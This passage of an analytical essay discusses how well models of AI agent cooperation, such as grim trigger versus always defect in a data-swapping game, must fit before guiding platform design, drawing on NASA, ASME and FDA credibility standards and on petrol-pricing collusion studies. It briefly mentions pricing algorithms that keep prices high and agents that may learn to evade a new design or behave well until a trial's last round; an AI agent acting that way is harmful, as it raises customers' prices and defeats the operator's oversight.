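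Calvano and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that field studies typically can't identify the mechanism behind high prices. The timing only partly fits their simulations. Margins at German petrol stations rose gradually, as expected if algorithms were learning, but far faster than Q-learning would allow at one price change an hour. The stations may well have used something other than Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in real pricing.

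### What the market data leave out

The German data include real customers, real costs and competitors that no experimenter paired. A simulation can show that two algorithms could keep prices high, but not that drivers paid more after stations adopted such software, or how much more. Field evidence of such an increase may be enough for an authority deciding whether to investigate.

Choosing a remedy requires more evidence than the average margin, because different pricing rules can produce the same margin. Nobody outside the companies saw the algorithms, so it remains unclear whether they learned, followed fixed rules or punished price cuts. Even years of price records may not help, because if neither station ever undercuts the other, the records contain no response to an undercut. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the software and test it in a copy of the market.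 Such a test should include the rival's software too, because the trained sellers behaved so differently with sellers they had not trained with.

The data also lack the sellers' instructions to the software, which could matter more than the algorithm. A ban on a particular learning method would not stop an owner from telling the software never to cut prices first. The data also don't show why headquarters chose the software. Margins might rise by the same amount whether a company bought it to save staff time or to soften competition.

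Other field studies report higher prices on Amazon and the Dutch platform Bol.com, but there seems to be very little comparable evidence about AI agents that negotiate, share data or divide up work. The studies of language-model agents discussed earlier all used games or simulations that researchers had set up.

Petrol is also unusually easy to study because it is a standard product sold in many small local markets, and the software arrived at a known time. On the data-swapping platform, the quality of a dataset is harder to observe than the price of a litre of petrol. But the platform's operator can record things that Assad and colleagues had to infer or do without, such as which version of an agent each company runs, when it changed and, if the companies agree, what instructions it received. The operator could also introduce a new rule to randomly chosen groups of companies on different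 dates, and then estimate its effect without relying on structural breaks or an instrument.

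## How much fit a design decision needs

The model behind a recommendation will still be somewhat wrong, however much of this evidence an operator collects. The remaining error matters if it could change the decision, so a designer cannot tell from any single score whether a model fits well enough.

### Grim trigger or permanent defection

Suppose a designer must choose between grim trigger and always defect for a data-swapping agent. A share p of the co-players use grim trigger, and the rest always defect. At a continuation probability d of 0.9, grim trigger earns an expected total of 30 against itself and 9 against a defector, while always defect earns 14 and 10. These are the same totals as for tit for tat in the evolutionary calculation. Grim trigger therefore earns more if p exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. At d = 0.55, the four totals fall to about 6.7, 1.2, 6.2 and 2.2, and p must exceed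 about 69%. In general, p must exceed (1 − d)/(3d − 1).

Suppose the designer's best estimate of p is 60%, give or take 20 percentage points. At d = 0.9 that is precise enough to choose grim trigger, which leads by 5.8 points even if p is only 40%. At d = 0.55 it is too imprecise to decide, because always defecting leads by 0.4 points if p is 40% and grim trigger leads by 0.2 points if p is 80%.

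The designer could measure p more precisely. Testing about 23 randomly chosen co-players gives a margin of error of 20 points at the 95% confidence level. If the true share is 60%, excluding the threshold requires a margin of 9 points, which takes about 110 tests. Even then, if one company supplies a third of the agents, a software update could move p by 33 points the next day.

Changing the design may be easier than refining the estimate of p. If the operator can raise d from 0.55 to 0.64, the threshold falls below 40%, and the original rough estimate is good enough. If the designer writes every agent's rule, and so sets p, nobody needs to estimate it at all. The designer would still have to measure d, and accuracy matters a great deal when d is near 0.55. Misjudging d by 0.05 there moves the threshold to 50% or 100%, while the same mistake around 0.9 moves it only to 3% or 10%.

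The designer's own company might reasonably stop measuring at this point, since the wrong choice at d = 0.55 lowers its score by at most about 0.4 points. The choice matters far more to its partners, who average 6.5 points against grim trigger and 1.6 against permanent defection when p is 60%. An operator who cares about both sides wouldn't consider the decision close.

### When the ranking is safe

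More generally, if each option's predicted value is wrong by at most e, the predicted ranking of two options is correct whenever their predicted values differ by more than 2e. In the worst case, the option that looks better is worth e less than predicted and the other is worth e more, which narrows the gap by 2e.

With p at 60% and d at 0.9, the predicted scores are 21.6 points for grim trigger and 12.4 for always defecting. The gap is 9.2 points, so the ranking holds if each prediction is off by less than 4.6. At d = 0.55 the gap is 0.13 points, so each error must be below 0.07, or about 1.5% of what either rule earns.

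The 2e rule is cautious, because errors often shift the values of both options in the same direction. For example, if d = 0.9 and p turns out to be 80%, grim trigger is worth 4.2 points more than predicted and always defecting is worth 0.8 more. A model that overrates every design by five points fits badly but still ranks them correctly. A designer who can measure the difference between two designs directly, for example in a side-by-side trial, should use the error in that difference instead of 2e.

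Conversely, a model can have a decent average fit and still not help designers choose between two rules. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's learning model has a typical error of 12 percentage points for unseen sessions, and its error is larger in some sessions. If it predicted 45% cooperation under one rule and 60% under the other, the 15-point gap would be well below 24 points, twice the typical error. A high completeness score wouldn't show that the model could help either, because completeness compares a model with the best achievable prediction, which may itself be off by more than half the gap.

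### Errors outside the tested conditions

A designer can put a rough limit on e by comparing predictions with test results, where tests exist. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), written mainly for spacecraft and their operations, has useful terms for where this works. A validation point is a set of input values at which the model's results compared well with measurements. The domain of validation is the region that encloses these points, and the domain of operation is the region in which the real system runs or will run. No measurement limits e where a platform operates outside the domain of validation.

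Models of cooperation can be wrong even inside that domain, because behaviour can change abruptly. Suppose a model's predictions were within five points of the results at d = 0.4 and d = 0.9. A platform with d = 0.6 lies between these values, but it is also at the risk-dominance threshold in the data-swapping game. If the model is slightly wrong about where agents start to cooperate, its forecast for that platform could be off by far more than five points.

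Some conditions, such as the version of a co-player's language model, may never vary in the tests, and a hundred more trials of the same kind wouldn't show what happens when they do. Agents may also learn to evade the new design, and errors recorded before it existed can't show whether they will.

NASA's minimum for a good comparison is that the uncertainty intervals around the model's result and the measurement overlap. Suppose a simulation predicts 85% clean data, give or take 15 points, and the logs show 60%, give or take 15. The intervals overlap between 70% and 75%, although the central figures are 25 points apart. NASA therefore also requires modellers to define specific criteria for a favourable comparison. A designer choosing between two options could require the model's errors to be less than half the gap between those options.

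### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

Nobody can be certain of e outside a laboratory, so the designer has to decide how sure to be. In several branches of engineering, the certainty needed depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The standard rates a model's influence on a decision and the decision's possible consequences on five levels each, and assigns a colour to every combination.

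| Influence of the model | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: the only information | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant: the main information | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate: balanced with other evidence | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor: limited support for observations | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
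| Negligible: minimal support for observations | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Models in the red boxes are clear candidates for the full standard. For models in the yellow boxes, managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply it, and for those in the green boxes there is no pressing reason to apply it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses the same two factors in V&V 40, its standard for models of medical devices. According to slides on a website of the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, the resulting risk sets the thresholds that the evidence must reach. If developers can't reach them, they may have to redefine the context of use, which is the model's intended role. On the data-swapping platform, that could mean using the model to predict only whether longer contracts help, not how much.

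The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on V&V 40 in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which covers models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. It excludes standalone machine-learning models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*). The three bodies borrowed from one another, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. NASA (2026) mentions in a handbook on applying its standard that V&V 40 adapts several of NASA's concepts.

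In 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI in drug development that applies the same two factors. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes an example in which a drug can have a life-threatening side effect and an AI model is used to decide which patients go home and which stay in hospital. The model's influence is high because nothing else is used to make the decision, and the consequence of sending the wrong patient home is also high. If a doctor also examined every patient, the model's influence would fall, but a patient wrongly sent home would be in just as much danger.

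These frameworks leave a lot to judgment. *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, published by the simulation engineers' association NAFEMS, reports that the V&V 40 committee wanted each organisation to determine its own risk, and that NASA, by contrast, prescribes a level of evidence for each level of risk. But in the 2024 edition of its standard, NASA encourages managers and other interested parties to set the thresholds.

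NASA grades the evidence from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, such as verification, validation, the quality of the input data and how well the modellers know which inputs strongly affect the results. It advises against combining the grades. A model with a 4 for verification and a 0 for validation would average 2, the same as a model with a 2 for both, even though the first might be coded flawlessly and not resemble anything in the world.

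*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, by the software vendor ESRD, objects that charts of these grades show how mature a process is but don't quantify the prediction error that matters for a decision. The criticism is fair to the charts but less fair to the standard as a whole, because the upper grades for uncertainty require numerical estimates of the uncertainty in the results.

The objection does point out that the coloured boxes don't show how accurate the predictions must be. A choice between grim trigger and always defecting could land in the same box at d = 0.9 and at d = 0.55, but at d = 0.55 it needs predictions about 70 times as accurate. The designer needs the 2e rule to work out how small the errors must be, and the stakes to decide how much evidence to require that they are that small.

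### Rating a recommendation for the platform

Suppose a model's results favor longer contracts and reciprocating agents for the whole data-swapping platform, which has an annual budget of $1.5 million. If the new design fails after a full launch, the operator loses $300,000, or 20% of the budget. On NASA's example cost scale, anything above 15% is catastrophic and anything below 5% is minor. A one-month trial with a few pairs of companies would cost $10,000, less than 1% of the budget.

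| Decision | Influence of the model | Consequence | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trial, with only the model to go on | Controlling | Minor | Yellow |
| Launch everywhere, with only the model to go on | Controlling | Catastrophic | Red |
| Launch everywhere after a successful trial | Minor | Catastrophic | Yellow |

The equations are the same in all three rows. The trial moves the launch from red to yellow because the operator now relies mostly on observations of the real platform. This assumes the trial counts as what NASA calls "some" test information about the real system, rather than "limited" information. NASA doesn't give numbers for either. If a month with a few pairs counts only as limited, the model's influence may be moderate, and the launch is still in a red box.

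The consequences should include harm to people outside the platform. NASA wants its users to interpret the affected people broadly, including the public. For two pricing agents, a recommendation that works might harm customers by raising the prices they pay.

NASA's grades for validation also translate fairly easily. The right-hand column is one way to apply them to the data-swapping agents.

| Grade | What the model's results must match | On the platform |
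|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in actual operation, over its full range | Logs of deployed agents under every contract length and type of partner |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | The same versions of the agents in a realistic copy of the platform |
| 2 | A sufficiently similar system | Comparable agents on another platform |
| 1 | No data yet, but the concept suits the problem | A sound argument that the exchanges form a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
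| 0 | Insufficient evidence | A reciprocity model taken from a textbook without any such argument |

On this scale, most of the models discussed so far would get a 1 as grounds for advice about the platform. Experiments with people would get a 2 only if people are similar enough to the agents, and the results for language models give little reason to assume they are. The scale also comes from a field where the tested object stays the same. A fuel tank doesn't change its behaviour when engineers adopt a new valve design, but a company may well change its agent when the operator adopts a new contract.

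The 2026 handbook adds guidance on AI. According to NASA, the standard should apply in most cases where an AI system is the model, or contributes heavily to its results, and the purpose is to predict how a real system will respond. It may apply less well to chatbots that only help with the modelling. A language model that simulates future customers falls in the first group. A language model that a company deploys to swap data is part of the real system whose response is being predicted.

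NASA recommends judging an AI model by examining where its training data came from and testing the model on independent data. The training data should include abnormal situations as well as normal ones, and modellers should check for coincidental patterns and for data that are too clean. NASA concedes that these checks may be difficult or impossible for commercial systems, and that even "open" models often come without their training data. An operator who simulates co-players with such a model can still test it against real exchanges, but can't rule out that the model has memorised the standard advice about the game.

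### Whether an untested model can justify a trial

Some critics think a model without empirical support shouldn't influence decisions at all. Heath, Hill and Ciarallo, whose survey Arnold cites, found that 65% of 279 agent-based models lacked complete validation, which they defined as checking both a model's mechanisms and its results against the real system. They call incomplete validation unacceptable, even for models meant only to suggest hypotheses.

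Arnold is a little less strict. He exempts models that work as thought experiments, and allows advice from a model of a situation that doesn't exist yet. For instance, a city could learn from Schelling's segregation model that its districts may stay segregated even after racism has declined. But the model's basic assumption about households' tolerance must be one that research can confirm. By the same standard, a modeller could assume a reputation system that no platform has built, but would have to check that agents recognise junk data before assuming that they do.

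Arnold also discusses two defences of less tested models. The economist Robert Sugden treats models such as Schelling's as credible counterfactual worlds from which we can learn about the real one. Arnold replies that without data we can't tell a credible world from an incredible one. Joshua Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, just an unwritten one. An operator who rejects the formal model will probably rely on a hunch instead, but an experienced operator's hunch may rest on more data than the model does, so the formal model isn't necessarily the better guide.

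A more practical defence is that advice to run a cheap, reversible trial needs much less support than advice to launch. Suppose the new design would bring the platform $200,000 if it works and cost $300,000 if it fails. Let π be the probability that it works. Launching at once is worth

200,000π − 300,000(1 − π) = 500,000π − 300,000,

which is positive only if π is above 60%. Suppose instead that a $10,000 trial shows reliably whether the design works, and the operator launches it only if it does. The plan is then worth

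200,000π − 10,000,

which is positive if π is above 5%. The operator should skip the trial only if π is above about 97%. A model that raises the chance of success from negligible to one in ten is therefore good enough to justify the trial and nowhere near good enough to justify the launch.

The argument is weaker if the trial can give the wrong result. If one in five bad designs passes, the plan is worth 260,000π − 70,000, so π has to exceed 27% for the plan to be worthwhile. A short trial could easily be that unreliable if the agents behave well until the last round or the design fails only in large groups.

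Trials also can't always be fully reversed. A company can't take back a dataset it has sent. If a failed upload makes a grim-trigger agent defect, ending the trial won't restore the partnership, and agents that keep records may distrust each other long afterwards. The operator can limit this damage by using data of little value and deleting the agents' records at the end, though agents without records may behave differently.

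A 5% chance of success is also an easy standard to meet. Modellers have produced a counterexample to each of Axelrod's main conclusions, so an operator could find some model to support a trial of almost any design. An operator with thirty candidate designs and money for three trials needs a reason to prefer some of them. A model that has predicted behaviour in unfamiliar games provides a better reason than one that has only shown that a design could work.

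With those limits, the permissive view is right for deciding whether to run a trial, but a launch needs the fit that the demanding view requires. Engineers already use models this way. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), a worked example of the V&V 40 framework, describes a model that identifies the worst-case size of the metal tray in an artificial knee for fatigue testing, so a physical test still follows.

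NASA relies on models more than most industries because it often builds one-of-a-kind systems that it can't test extensively in flight. Its handbook contrasts this with commercial aviation, where hours of test flights can reduce the risk. A data-swapping platform is usually closer to commercial aviation, because its operator can test a rule on a few pairs of companies first. The operator therefore has little excuse for launching the rule everywhere based on a model alone.

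### Checklists for reporting

Readers can judge whether the evidence suits the decision only if modellers report the right things. NASA's 2026 handbook contains a worksheet for planning, building and using a model, and lists what should accompany the results:

- how critical the decision is, and the risk of relying on the model for it;
- the uncertainty of the results;
- caveats, such as violated assumptions, unmet acceptance criteria or use outside the tested limits;
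- the credibility grades and the findings of any technical reviews;
- the qualifications of the people involved and the state of the documentation.

A project must follow the standard only if an official directive cites it, although NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions. The FDA marks its draft on AI in drug development as nonbinding and not for implementation. According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility*, developers following the draft would write a plan for establishing the model's credibility, with effort in proportion to the risk.

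The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) standardises how researchers describe agent-based simulations. With it, Radax and Rengs would have needed fewer than 128 versions. But Arnold (2014) points out that the protocol didn't explicitly include empirical validation. A model could therefore follow it perfectly without resembling any real system.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues cite calls for researchers who use language-model agents in place of people to claim only what their robustness checks and comparisons with data support. This is a sensible rule for papers, but a designer can't use it to work out which error would matter.

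A design recommendation could therefore also state when its advice reverses. An operator told to "use grim trigger at d = 0.55 only if more than 69% of co-players use it" knows to measure that share, and can see that an estimate of 60%, give or take 20 points, isn't precise enough.
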